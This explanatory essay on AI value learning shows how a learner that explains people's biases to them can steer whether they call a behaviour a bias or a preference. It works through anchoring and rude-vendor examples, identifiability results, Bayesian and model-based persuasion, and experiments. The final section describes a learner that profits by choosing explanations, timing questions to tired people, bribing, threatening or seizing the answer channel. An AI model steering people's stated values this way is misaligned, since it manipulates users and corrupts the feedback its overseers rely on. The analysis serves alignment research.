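# How an AI can steer human values by choosing which explanations of bias to give

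## Why would an AI explain people's biases to them in order to learn their values?

Value learning is the area of AI research that studies how machines can infer what people want, so that nobody has to specify it all in advance. A system that does this, called a value learner, then acts on what it has inferred. It might do a person's shopping or, more ambitiously, advise a government. Its main evidence is behaviour. If someone keeps buying dark chocolate, the system infers that they like it and buys more.

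People also do many things that don't reflect what they value. They pay too much after hearing a large number, or put off the thing they most want to finish. An AI that is learning someone's values from their behaviour therefore has to distinguish preferences from biases. A preference is something the person values, which the AI should serve. A bias is a systematic influence on behaviour that doesn't reflect what the person values, and the AI should correct for it. If the AI mistakes a bias for a preference, it will reinforce the bias. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will overrule the person while trying to help.

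An obvious remedy is for the AI to explain the behaviour to the person and ask whether they stand by it. But behaviour usually has several true explanations, and a person may accept it under one and reject it under another. Steering means changing the person's answer through the choice of explanation, whether or not anyone intends to.

All of this assumes that an AI should serve people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls that view "preferentist" and disputes it, arguing that preferences miss much of the meaning of human values and that some values may not be comparable on one scale. An AI built on a richer notion of value would probably still have to distinguish what people care about from what merely influences their choices.

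### Three prices for a box of chocolates

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the problem with three cases in *Three anchorings*. In each case, changing one detail of a sale changes the price people will pay for chocolates.

Suppose a buyer thinks of the last two digits of their social security number, says whether they would pay that amount for a product, and then names the price they would actually pay. That price drifts towards the digits, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Almost everyone agrees that this is a bias, and Armstrong observes that nobody defends it as a sincere wish to pay prices close to recently heard numbers. If the buyer instead names different prices because one batch of the product is delicious and another is disgusting, almost nobody would call that a bias, since taste is close to being a synonym for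 preference.

The hard case is the rude vendor. Two people sell the same chocolates, one with ordinary politeness and the other very rudely. Armstrong ran no experiment, but he was confident that buyers would offer the rude vendor less. He expected people to disagree about whether the lower price is a bias, and both answers are plausible. The vendor's manners don't change the chocolate, which suggests that it is a bias. But buying something is also an interaction between two people, and many would say that manners matter there.

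Whether an AI classifies a behavior as a bias or a preference can change what it should do. Suppose a buyer will pay up to €10 for a box from a polite vendor and up to €6 for the same box from a rude one. Her AI shopping assistant finds the box at €8 from the rude vendor and €9 from the polite one. If the €4 gap is a bias, the box is worth €10 to her from either vendor, and the assistant should buy the cheaper one from the rude vendor. If the gap is a preference, the rude vendor's box costs €2 more than it is worth to her, and the assistant should buy from the polite vendor.

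To an outside observer, the number, the manners and the taste all work the same way, in that changing a detail changes the price. In a companion essay, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposes that we need a theory of what should not matter to tell them apart. Wanting cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch is not a contradiction, because everyone accepts that appetite can depend on the time of day. But everyone agrees that two random digits should not affect the price someone will pay. In the essay's versions of the vendor case, the vendor insults or compliments the buyer, either in private or in an exchange broadcast to the world. Armstrong regards a price that responds to public treatment as perfectly rational, and one that responds to private treatment as somewhere between that and a bias. The buyer may behave identically in both versions, but an onlooker can see more reasons to care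 about the public treatment.

### Why watching is not enough

Observing the buyer for longer would not settle the vendor case for a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning, the usual technique for inferring goals from behaviour. The technique assumes that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. Random slips average out over many observations, but a bias pushes choices the same way every time, so more data makes the learner more confident that the bias is a preference. Some methods look for particular biases alongside preferences, but they need some prior idea of which biases to look for.

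In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a learner could work out someone's preferences and irrationality together, with no such head start. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each situation, higher for what the person wants more. The planner *p* turns the reward function into a policy π, the complete list of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the test as generous as possible, they gave the learner perfect knowledge of π, so it could learn nothing more by watching the person.

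Even a single choice can be explained by opposite values. Suppose a shopper buys a box when she could have walked away. Buying might be worth 1 to her and leaving 0, and she picks the option with the highest value. Or buying might be worth −1 and leaving 0, and she picks the lowest. The same is true of everything she does, because her behavior stays the same if we reverse the sign of every reward and replace a planner that seeks the best with one that seeks the worst. If a planner *p* with reward *R* produces behavior π, define the opposite planner by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so a fully rational agent and a fully anti-rational agent with the opposite rewards act alike in every situation.

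The general result is stronger. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner outputs π when given that reward function. To prove this, take a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Combined with an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, this means that whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

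Theorems of this kind often lose their force once one prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Here that preference does little to rule out the shopper who hates everything she buys, though nobody seriously believes in her. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. By that measure, the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the pair it mirrors, because flipping two signs adds only a few symbols to the program.

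Other unwanted pairs are close to the shortest that exist. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so it cannot be much shorter than π. One such pair combines a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair consists of π and a line or two of code. It describes a person whose every act is exactly what she wants, even when she gives an anchored price. A pair that describes her as wanting nothing and acting on fixed habits is equally short.

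The argument has two weaknesses, both of which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description. Their result holds for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Second, the claim that the sensible account of a human being is more complicated than these degenerate ones is a conjecture. There is good reason to believe it, though. A sensible account of anchoring would have to record how strongly the digits influence people, and why they seem to have more influence for chocolate than for wine, while the degenerate accounts need no such details. Even if the conjecture failed, the problem of reversed signs would remain, because simplicity cannot distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposites.

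The ambiguity also arises without an exotic planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds three kings and two tens, and can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. If she calls, she may want the money and think, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a large win, and think from his confident play that he does have them. Her call is consistent with both motives, even though they are exact opposites for this hand.

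People nonetheless routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which wishes are likely and what roughly rational conduct looks like. They call these normative assumptions. A value learner needs some too, and it cannot get them from observed behaviour.

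### The different things called bias

In the planner model, a bias is any difference between a person's planner and a perfectly rational one. Ordinary and scientific uses of the word are looser and cover things that have little in common except being unwelcome.

Some biases are failures of calculation, as when a person with limited time or memory does not work out the consequences of a decision. In weakness of will, both competing wishes are real, but one gets more weight at the moment of choice than the person would give it on reflection. Priming, where it works, changes which considerations come to mind. A prejudice has the same form as any other like or dislike, but it is a bias because the person would rather not have it. Even a preference that someone endorses can act as a bias if it crowds out another that they endorse more. A bias can also develop over many choices without any single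 one being at fault, as when a recommender system shows people what they already agree with, they click, and their views gradually harden.

These differences matter to anyone who plans to settle the question by asking people. Someone who has added wrongly will almost always disown the answer once they see the correct sum. Someone asked about a prejudice or a lapse of will is deciding what to endorse as much as reporting a fact. The rude-vendor discount could fit several of these categories. Irritation might have distorted the buyer's estimate of what the chocolate is worth, or she might dislike giving money to someone who treats people badly.

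Defining preferences as whatever remains once the biases are gone does not help either. The definition would be circular, because the account of bias used here already refers to what the person values.

### The explanation test

Alice could tell an observer what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the observer could also work it out from the procedure in her head, if they knew what each part of it stood for. Nobody yet knows this about the human brain in enough detail, so asking seems more practical. But people are often unaware of what influences them, so the learner has to explain it to them before asking. This method, the explanation test, works as follows.

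1. The learner notices that some feature of a situation changes what the person does. The buyer offers €10 to polite vendors and €6 to rude ones.
2. It works out why, and settles on an explanation to give.
3. It gives the person that explanation.
4. It asks whether, knowing this, the person stands by the behaviour.
5. It records a verdict. If the person stands by the behaviour, the learner files it as a preference, and if the person disowns it, as a bias.
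6. It acts on the verdict, by avoiding rude vendors on the buyer's behalf or by ignoring their manners.

The test is appealing because it supplies an assumption that behaviour could not, namely that whatever a person endorses once they understand its cause counts as a preference. This assumption is modest, since programmers don't have to list human biases and the decision stays with the person whose values are at stake. It also gives the expected result in easy cases. A buyer who learns that two random digits changed how much she offered will presumably want the effect removed, while one who learns that she paid more for the delicious chocolates because they were delicious will presumably see nothing to correct.

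The test also fits a common definition of true preferences as the choices people would make if they had full information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. Some philosophical theories of what it is good to desire are based on a similar idea. Explaining a person's bias to them gives them unusually relevant information, so the test looks like a small, practical step towards that ideal.

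Asking people about their values still has well-known weaknesses. *Normative assumptions* begins with the fact that people lie, mislead and leave things out. A developer could try to filter out unreliable answers by training the system on examples of lies and half-truths, but people have to label those examples, and their labels can be unreliable too. If someone's statement "I am not racist" is doubtful, their labelling it as true doesn't make it more credible. Armstrong suggested that people pick out the emotions and life stories they care about most, teach the system to recognise those, and only then let it ask questions. He conceded that someone else could invoke different stories about the same behaviour and get different answers.

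That concession leads to a worse problem than lying, because the problem affects people who answer honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner cannot "simply" use a person's own view of their rationality, because that view depends on the person's history and on how someone presents the issue. Part of their evidence is a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of a puzzle about choices between gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers.

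### When there is no settled answer to find

A change of mind is harmless if it brings someone closer to what they valued all along. But an old survey experiment gives reason to doubt that people always have such values to begin with.

In 1948 interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. Some respondents heard the question about Communist reporters first, and others heard it second.

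| Share answering yes | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Admit Communist reporters to the United States | 37% | 73% |
| Admit American reporters to a Communist country | 90% | 66% |

The figures for Communist reporters come from *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018). Some accounts differ by a point. For example, *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), which reproduces the wording of the questions, gives 36% instead of 37%. The figures for American reporters are the ones usually given alongside those for Communist reporters. The experiment is often dated to 1950, the year it was published.

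Each person heard the questions in only one order, so the table doesn't show which individuals would have changed their answers. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 36 of every 100 people would have answered the question about Communist reporters differently had it come in the other position.

The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. Someone who has just demanded entry for American reporters finds it awkward to refuse the same to the other side. According to Stark and colleagues, such an effect requires that people accept the norm, favour one party over the other, and not think of the norm until the second question brings it up. On this account, nobody deceived the respondents. The earlier question reminded them of fairness, which they already cared about and which then competed with their existing distrust of Communist countries. The same reminder can raise or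 lower support. In a 1947 survey about political donations, approval of donations by labour unions fell from 23% to 16% when the question followed one about businesses, while approval of donations by businesses rose from 14% to 24% when it followed the one about unions.

It is less clear how far the effect reaches. A repeat of the reporters experiment in 1980 found a considerably smaller shift. One suggestion was that a better-educated public thinks of fairness unprompted. Stark and colleagues ran the donations experiment in a range of countries between 2013 and 2015. They found the effect in the countries that met their conditions, but education made no difference to its size.

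Question order also doesn't affect everyone. The survey researcher Tom W. Smith reanalyzed the later reporters data in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*. He found that hearing the Communist question first lowered support for American reporters only among people who had just refused to admit Communist ones, though he warned that the order also affected who was in that group. In data on other topics, he found some of the largest shifts among people in the middle of the scale, and guessed that many of them had no fixed attitude. He found only weak support for this guess. On government spending, the middle group contained more non-voters than the whole sample (32.8% against 22.3%), but there was no difference on the other topic he tested.

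Some of the Americans surveyed in 1948 surely had a firm position on press freedom or national security, and would have given the same answer whichever question came first. The rest had no settled view, so different reasonable questions brought out different answers. We can call their value underdetermined. There may be no fact about which of their possible answers was the real one. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that a factual question, such as how many rooms a house has, has a true value for each respondent, at least in principle, which a badly worded question gets wrong, while an opinion question may have no such value. Respondents who were asked about American reporters first had fairness in mind and the others did not, but the survey gives us no basis for calling either state of mind the undistorted one.

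The explanation test asks for opinions of this sort. A buyer who has never considered whether a vendor's manners should affect a price is in much the same position as those respondents. The explanation brings some considerations to mind and leaves others out, and she answers sincerely based on the ones she has in mind. The learner then classifies the €4 discount as a bias or a preference, although it may have been neither until the learner asked. The learner cannot check her answer against her earlier view, because she did not have one.

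## How can the choice of explanation decide the answer?

The buyer who offers €10 to a polite vendor and €6 to a rude one may have several reasons for the difference. Suppose all four of these statements are true of her:

- The vendor's rudeness irritated her, and while she was irritated the chocolates looked less appetising.
- She had just come from an unusually charming vendor, and the contrast made the second one seem ruder than he would have on another day.
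- She dislikes giving money to people who treat others badly.
- She suspects that a vendor who is careless with customers is careless with stock too.

If a value learner gives her the first or second explanation, she will probably say that the discount was a mistake. If it gives her the third, she will probably say that she meant it. The fourth describes a guess that rude vendors sell staler chocolates. She would keep the discount if the guess were right and drop it if it were wrong, so neither verdict of the explanation test fits.

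The statements can be true together because causes can add up. In a simpler case, irritation and disapproval each take €2 off her offer, lowering it from €10 to €6. Only the disapproval reflects her values, so the rude vendor's box is really worth €8 to her. If the learner truthfully mentions only the irritation and she disowns the whole discount, her shopping assistant will treat the box as worth €10. With the rude vendor charging €8 and the polite one €9, the assistant will buy from the rude vendor. She gains nothing from that purchase, but she would have gained €1 by buying from the polite vendor.

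### What the explainer chooses

Anyone explaining the discount must make at least six choices. Each can shift the answer in either direction, even if everything the explainer says about the buyer is true.

| Choice | Pulls towards "bias" | Pulls towards "preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Which cause to name | Irritation made the chocolates look worse | She dislikes paying people who behave badly |
| Comparison case | The same box from the polite vendor | A rude waiter whom she refused to tip |
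| Label | A mood effect | A standard of conduct |
| Order | The identical chocolates first, then the rudeness | The rudeness first, then the chocolates |
| How much to say | Only the change in price and what set it off | Also her past remarks about how sellers should behave |
| Closing question | "Should a stranger's bad mood set your prices?" | "Should rude vendors get as much as polite ones?" |

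An explanation usually answers why one thing happened and not another, so the choice of comparison often determines which cause it names. If the question is why she offered €6 and not €10 for the same box of chocolates, the answer has to be the vendor's manners, because the chocolates are identical. His manners then look like an intrusion on a decision about chocolate. If the question is why she offered €6 and didn't walk away, the answer is that she likes the chocolates enough to put up with him. Both answers are correct, but the second makes her look tolerant and gives her little to disown.

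Order can matter even when the content stays the same, as it did when interviewers in 1948 asked about Communist and American reporters. Detail matters because a short explanation singles out one cause, which the listener may reasonably take to be the main one. A closing question can undo a balanced explanation by drawing attention to one side. An explainer cannot avoid these choices by being brief, because they still have to choose what to leave out.

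Steering therefore needs no lie. Even a learner that picks the first true explanation it finds will affect the verdict.

The learner can influence the answer in three ways. It can tell the person about another possible cause of their reaction, choose which evidence about them to gather, or give them a new interpretation of facts they already know.

### Explaining a value away

A person's reaction is evidence of their values only to the extent that nothing else would have produced it. Once they learn that another cause was present, the reaction is weaker evidence of their values, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

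Wentworth and Lorell, in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, give the example of escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries the dish, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then they learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their opinion. Next they hear that the dish is healthy. This gives them no pleasure, but it raises their opinion a little because they already know they value health. Finally they reflect that they automatically recoil from putting insects in their mouth, so they would have felt disgusted whether or not the dish offended anything they care about. They decide that the disgust is weak evidence of what they value and partly restore their earlier opinion, though they may still feel some disgust.

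On this view, people learn about their own values much as they learn about anything else, using pleasure and disgust as evidence. If so, new evidence can shift their conclusions about their values, as it can shift any other reasoner's conclusions.

Suppose a reaction has two possible causes, a value and a quirk. Each is present with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and either is enough to produce the reaction. There are four equally likely cases: value only, quirk only, both, and neither. The reaction rules out the last. The value is present in two of the remaining three cases, so its probability is 2/3. If the person then learns that the quirk is present, only two cases are left, quirk only and both, and the probability of the value falls to 1/2.

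In the buyer's case, the value is disapproval of rude sellers, and the quirk is irritation that spreads to the goods. She first thinks she probably meant the discount, but after the learner tells her about the irritation, she thinks the chances are about even. The learner's explanation is true and relevant, and she has reasoned correctly from it.

If the learner always reported whether the quirk was present, her belief in the value would not shift on average. When the reaction has occurred, the quirk is present two times in three, and learning this lowers her belief to 1/2. The quirk is absent one time in three, and learning this makes her certain of the value. Her average belief is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, the same as her starting belief. But if the learner mentions only the quirks it finds, and she doesn't know that it looked, her average belief falls to 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3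 = 5/9. A learner that mentioned only the absence of quirks would raise the average to 7/9. Neither learner would ever say anything false. She could protect herself by treating silence as evidence, but only if she knew what the learner had looked for.

In this example, explaining away removes the evidence that the reaction provided and returns her to her starting point of 1/2, but it cannot take her any lower, however many quirks are named. Suppose each quirk produces the reaction only half the time, while the value always does. One quirk leaves the probability of the value at 2/3, two leave it at 4/7, and more bring it closer to 1/2 without passing it. A buyer who hears about her irritation and concludes that she didn't mean the discount has gone further than the evidence allows, because both causes may be present. The explanation test makes this mistake easy because it calls for a single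 verdict on the whole discount.

The calculation also depends on someone first deciding which cause is the quirk. The escamoles eater treats an aversion to insects as separate from their values. Another person might say they care about not eating insects, and then there would be nothing to explain away. When the learner describes the buyer's irritation as a quirk, it answers part of the question that she is supposed to answer in the test.

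### Choosing which evidence to gather

Explaining away shifted the buyer's average belief only when the learner withheld some of its findings. Requiring the learner to report everything it finds would prevent that shift, but the learner could still steer the buyer by choosing what to investigate.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can sway a perfectly rational listener who knows the persuader's aim. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. With the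 investigation that best serves the prosecutor, she convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that he designed it to maximise convictions.

The same numbers can illustrate the explanation test. In this example, 100 buyers all give rude vendors a discount. The discount is a bias for 30 of them and a preference for the other 70, but no buyer knows which group she is in. Each will call her discount a bias if she thinks the probability that it is one is at least 0.5. Without an explanation, every buyer puts that probability at 0.3 and says she meant to give the discount, so the rate of "bias" verdicts is 0.

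Now suppose the learner can check how each buyer rated the taste of the rude vendor's chocolates. Every buyer whose discount is a bias rated them lower than usual, because irritation had affected her judgement. Of the buyers who meant the discount, 3 in 7 also rated them lower because they were irritated. The learner truthfully tells every buyer what it found.

| | Rated the taste lower | Rated it the same | Total |
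|---|---|---|---|
| Discount is a bias | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Discount is a preference | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of 100 buyers, 60 learn that they rated the taste lower, and 30 of those 60 have a bias. Each of the 60 correctly puts her probability of bias at 0.5 and calls her discount a bias. The other 40 are certain that they meant their discount. The share of buyers who call their discount a bias has risen from 0 to 60%, but the average probability they give to having a bias is still 0.3, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

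No truthful check could produce a higher share of "bias" verdicts. Whatever the learner investigates, a rational person's beliefs afterwards must average out to the belief she started with. Every "bias" verdict requires a belief of at least 0.5, so if *q* is the share of such verdicts, the average belief is at least 0.5*q*. That average is 0.3, so *q* cannot exceed 0.6. In general, the highest possible share is the starting belief divided by the belief needed for the verdict. If buyers called the discount a bias only at 0.75 or above, the highest possible share would be 40%.

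The check doesn't help the buyers, because 30 of the 100 verdicts are wrong with or without it. Without it, every buyer with a bias says that she meant her discount, and with it, 30 buyers disown a discount that they did mean. A learner aiming for "preference" verdicts would choose a check that reveals nothing and get all 100. An honest learner can therefore obtain any rate of "bias" verdicts from 0 to 60%, depending on what it investigates.

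Choosing the evidence helps a persuader when the listener's decision depends on a cut-off. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he benefits when she would not otherwise do what he wants and small changes in her belief would not change her decision. He can then choose evidence that moves her belief far enough towards his side to change her decision in some cases, and moves it away in others, where she would have decided against him anyway. A verdict of bias or preference has the same kind of cut-off. If the learner instead recorded the buyer's degree of belief and acted in proportion to it, choosing the evidence would not change the result on average.

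The 60% also depends on knowing the buyers' initial belief in "bias". If it were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the same finding would raise it only to about 0.37, and none of them would call the discount a bias. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor in this position, who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt although the judge does. A value learner with a long record of someone's behaviour may make better estimates than an inexperienced prosecutor, but it could still be wrong about what the person currently thinks about themselves.

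### Reinterpreting what the person already knows

Many explanations of behaviour contain no new facts. The buyer may remember all her purchases and still not know how to interpret them. An explainer can then offer her an interpretation.

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study how people persuade others by interpreting facts for them. Their opening example is an estate agent who tells buyers that prices in a neighbourhood are high because of the schools. The buyers may already know about both, but the agent supplies the connection. They call such an interpretation a model, meaning an account of how likely the known facts would be under each possible truth. They assume that a person starts with a default model and switches to the explainer's if it makes the known facts at least as probable.

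An account can pass this test without being true. In one example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor correctly assumes that the chance of success has been the same throughout, and puts the chance for the next company at 57%. A persuader says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The persuader's account also fits the history better. The history has a probability of 8.3% under that account and 1.7% under the true one, because an account devised after the event can place the change exactly where the failures ended.

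Fit nevertheless limits how far an explainer can move someone. Suppose a person adopts a new account of their behaviour. By Bayes's rule, their new belief in "bias" is their prior belief multiplied by the probability of the record if it is a bias, divided by the overall probability of the record under the new account. The probability in the numerator cannot be more than 1. The denominator cannot be smaller than the fit of the default account, or the person would have kept the default. So:

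new belief in "bias" ≤ prior belief in "bias" ÷ probability of the record under the default account

The same limit applies to "preference". Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove the converse, that an explainer can bring about any belief within these limits if the person is willing to consider every possible account.

Suppose the buyer's record shows that she paid rude vendors less at the market but paid full price for boxes from vendors who had been rude by email. Her prior belief in "bias" is 0.3. Her default account is that she sometimes pays rude vendors less and sometimes doesn't. This account gives the record a probability of 0.4 whether "bias" or "preference" is true, so her belief stays at 0.3. The most her belief in "bias" can rise to is her prior divided by that probability, or 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. For "preference", the same calculation gives 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, which is more than 1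 and so sets no limit.

Two accounts give the most extreme answers. According to the first, irritation clouds her judgement only while the vendor is in front of her. A bias would then be certain to produce this record, while a real objection to rewarding rude people would produce it only one time in seven, because someone with that objection would usually have objected by email too. According to the second, she cares about courtesy between people who are face to face. A preference would then be certain to produce the record, and a bias could not have produced it, because a rude email would have irritated her as surely as a rude remark.

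| Account | Probability of the record if it is a bias | Probability if it is a preference | Overall fit | Resulting belief in "bias" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her default | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Heat of the moment | 1 | 1/7 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Face-to-face courtesy | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The overall fit weights the two probabilities by her prior. For the first account it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4, which just matches her default, and for the second it is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She will adopt whichever account she hears. One leads her to call the discount a bias and the other a preference, with no new evidence. If she heard both, she would choose the second because it fits better. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) points out that if rival explainers could each keep adding new data along with a better-fitting account, a listener guided by fit might switch between them indefinitely.

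The rule that beliefs must average out doesn't apply here. It held because the learner had to commit to an investigation before seeing the result, but now the learner can see the record first and then choose the explanation. If the buyer pays rude vendors full price by email, the learner can tell her that irritation affects her only in the heat of the moment. If she pays them less by email too, it can tell her that her irritation spreads to everything. She moves towards "bias" either way, which could not happen if she had decided in advance what each record would mean.

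The limit explains why the explanation test works in easy cases. Suppose the buyer whose price drifted towards two random digits gives only a 1% chance to the idea that she really wants to pay prices close to numbers she has just heard, and her default account gives her behaviour a probability of 0.5. No account can then raise her belief above 2%. The same limit applies to an investor in another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, who believes that 20% of actively managed funds are good and that 35% of funds had high returns last year. His broker might tell him that high returns are certain proof of a good fund. If that were true, only 20% of funds should have had them, which fits worse than what he already believes, so he rejects the story as too good to be true. A more modest account can still raise his confidence to 57%, enough for him to invest. Steering is easiest when the person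 gives both answers a fair chance and cannot explain their own behaviour well, as with the rude vendor.

Collecting more data on a person's behaviour may give an AI more freedom in how it explains that behaviour. Schwartzstein and Sunderam distinguish facts that the person will interpret in only one way, which constrain an explainer as they accumulate, from facts that are open to interpretation, which give the explainer more freedom. A long and varied record of open facts is improbable under any default explanation, so another explanation can more easily fit it better. Years of shopping data are mostly open to interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that an explainer has more influence when it can privately give each person an explanation suited to their existing beliefs, as a personal assistant can, than when it must tell everyone the same thing.

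All these limits require the person to have a prior belief that the explainer cannot simply replace. As Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge, if the explainer could also propose the prior, and the person were willing to accept it, the explainer could bring about any belief. Someone with an underdetermined value may be close to that situation. The buyer's prior of 0.3 was assumed to simplify the arithmetic. If she has never thought about the matter, the learner's explanation may supply her prior as well as her conclusion.

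### How people respond in experiments

People adopt interpretations from others who know no more than they do. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested this with participants who played investors and financial advisers. Both saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that its chief executive had changed once and that the chance of success might have changed too. The investor had to estimate the current chance, and the adviser sent the investor a message stating the year of the change and the chances of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate. In the main conditions, investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

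Only the third part of the message, the current chance of success, mattered to the investor's payoff. Advisers used the other two parts to make it believable. In one illustration, the company actually changed chief executive after year 6, and its chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic can move the change to year 3, so that several good years count towards the new chief executive, and lower the earlier chance to 33% to fit the years left before the change. The adviser can then claim that the current chance is 72%.

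Advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction they wanted, even when investors knew that their adviser had seen only the same ten years of data as they had. Messages that fitted the data better were more persuasive, and when Barron and Fries worsened only a message's fit, investors believed it less often. When investors had to choose between the process that had generated the data and one an adviser had invented, they chose the invented one 49% of the time. None of the three changes that Barron and Fries tested to protect investors brought the average investor closer to the truth. Their later registration, *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), includes a condition in which investors learn in every round what their adviser stands to gain.

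These investors were estimating a number with a correct value, and they earned more for getting close to it. The buyer has no such check on her answer, so the experiment probably doesn't exaggerate how easily an interpretation could sway her. But she knows far more about herself than an investor knows about a fictional company, and some accounts of her behaviour would strike her as absurd even if they fitted it well.

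It is less clear that people choose between accounts in the way the theory assumes. *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) reports an experiment with no persuader. Participants judged which of two bags a coloured ball came from. They saw two accounts of what the bags contained, each equally likely to be true. The experimenters told them what each account implied about the ball they had seen, so they only had to weigh the accounts.

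A third of the answers followed only the better-fitting account, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume people do. Another 12% followed the worse-fitting one, which Aina and Schneider attribute mainly to mistakes about which account fitted better. In 18% of answers, participants weighted the accounts equally and ignored the ball's evidence about which was true. Only 8% matched the correct calculation, so the rational listener on whom Kamenica and Gentzkow's 60% depends is uncommon, at least in this task.

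The experiment also tested the prediction that beliefs can move the same way whichever evidence people see. Aina and Schneider illustrate this with two bags of six balls. Under one account, bag A has one purple ball and bag B has three. Under the other, bag A has five and bag B has one. The rest are orange. If the ball drawn is purple, the second account fits better, and it makes bag A 83% likely. If the ball is orange, the first fits better, and it makes bag A 63% likely. Someone who always adopts the better-fitting account will therefore favour bag A whichever colour they see. The correct probability of bag A rises from 50% to 60% after a purple ball and falls to 43% after an orange one. When participants answered for both colours, half the pairs of answers moved in the same direction. They had no stake in the result and no previous opinion about the bags, so this effect does not require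 wishful thinking.

Fit is also not always easy to see. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) had participants choose between competing causal interpretations of data and found that certain features of an interpretation kept them from noticing that it fit poorly. More of them preferred complicated interpretations than preferred simple ones. If that carries over to explanations of one's own behaviour, people might choose an elaborate account of the buyer's irritation over a plain one that fits better, and the limit derived from fit would be weaker than it looks.

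In the vendor example, the learner can steer the buyer even if she doesn't fully adopt its heat-of-the-moment account. Suppose she averages that account with her default one. They fit the record equally well, so if she considers them equally plausible to begin with, she gives each half the weight. Her belief in "bias" becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.525, which is still enough for her to call the discount a bias. To keep her original answer, she would have to give the learner's account less than 4/9 of the weight. A good reason to do so would be that the learner devised it after seeing her record, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't correct for this, and even researchers find it hard to correct for in their own work.

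A belief of 0.525 is barely above even odds, yet the learner would record it simply as "bias". People may also ignore their doubts when they turn a belief into a decision. Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), in *Model Uncertainty*, asked participants to estimate the value of a company when either of two accounts might be correct. When the accounts were complex, participants acted as though only one were possible, even though they still reported being uncertain about which was right. A learner that asks the buyer only whether she stands by the discount would therefore miss her uncertainty.

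## When does a value learner gain by choosing one explanation over another?

So far it hasn't mattered to the learner whether the buyer calls her discount a bias or a preference, but it does matter if the learner's score depends on the values it learns from her. The learner's explanation affects her verdict, which sets the standard for its later actions, and one standard may be easier to meet than the other. A learner that can foresee this has a reason to give whichever explanation leads to the easier standard.

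Even a questioner with nothing to gain can change people's answers, as the interviewers did in 1948, and the more it interacts with someone, the more it can change their answers. These effects cause errors for a learner that only records answers, but a learner that must also satisfy the values people report can benefit from them.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, pointed out that an agent able to predict people's answers can choose whether and how to ask. It could put certain questions to certain people, or wait until they are tired. It could also choose which hypothetical cases to present. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the cases are formally similar, so an agent that has to generalise from examples could use the one that suits it. At the extreme,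 it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and write the answers itself. Choosing among true explanations is milder than these methods but harder to forbid, because the learner has to explain the behaviour somehow.

The incentive arises only when learning and acting overlap. Developers usually learn a reward function first and then train an agent to maximise it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting. One example is an assistant that asks the buyer about rude vendors this week and shops for her next week, while still learning what she likes.

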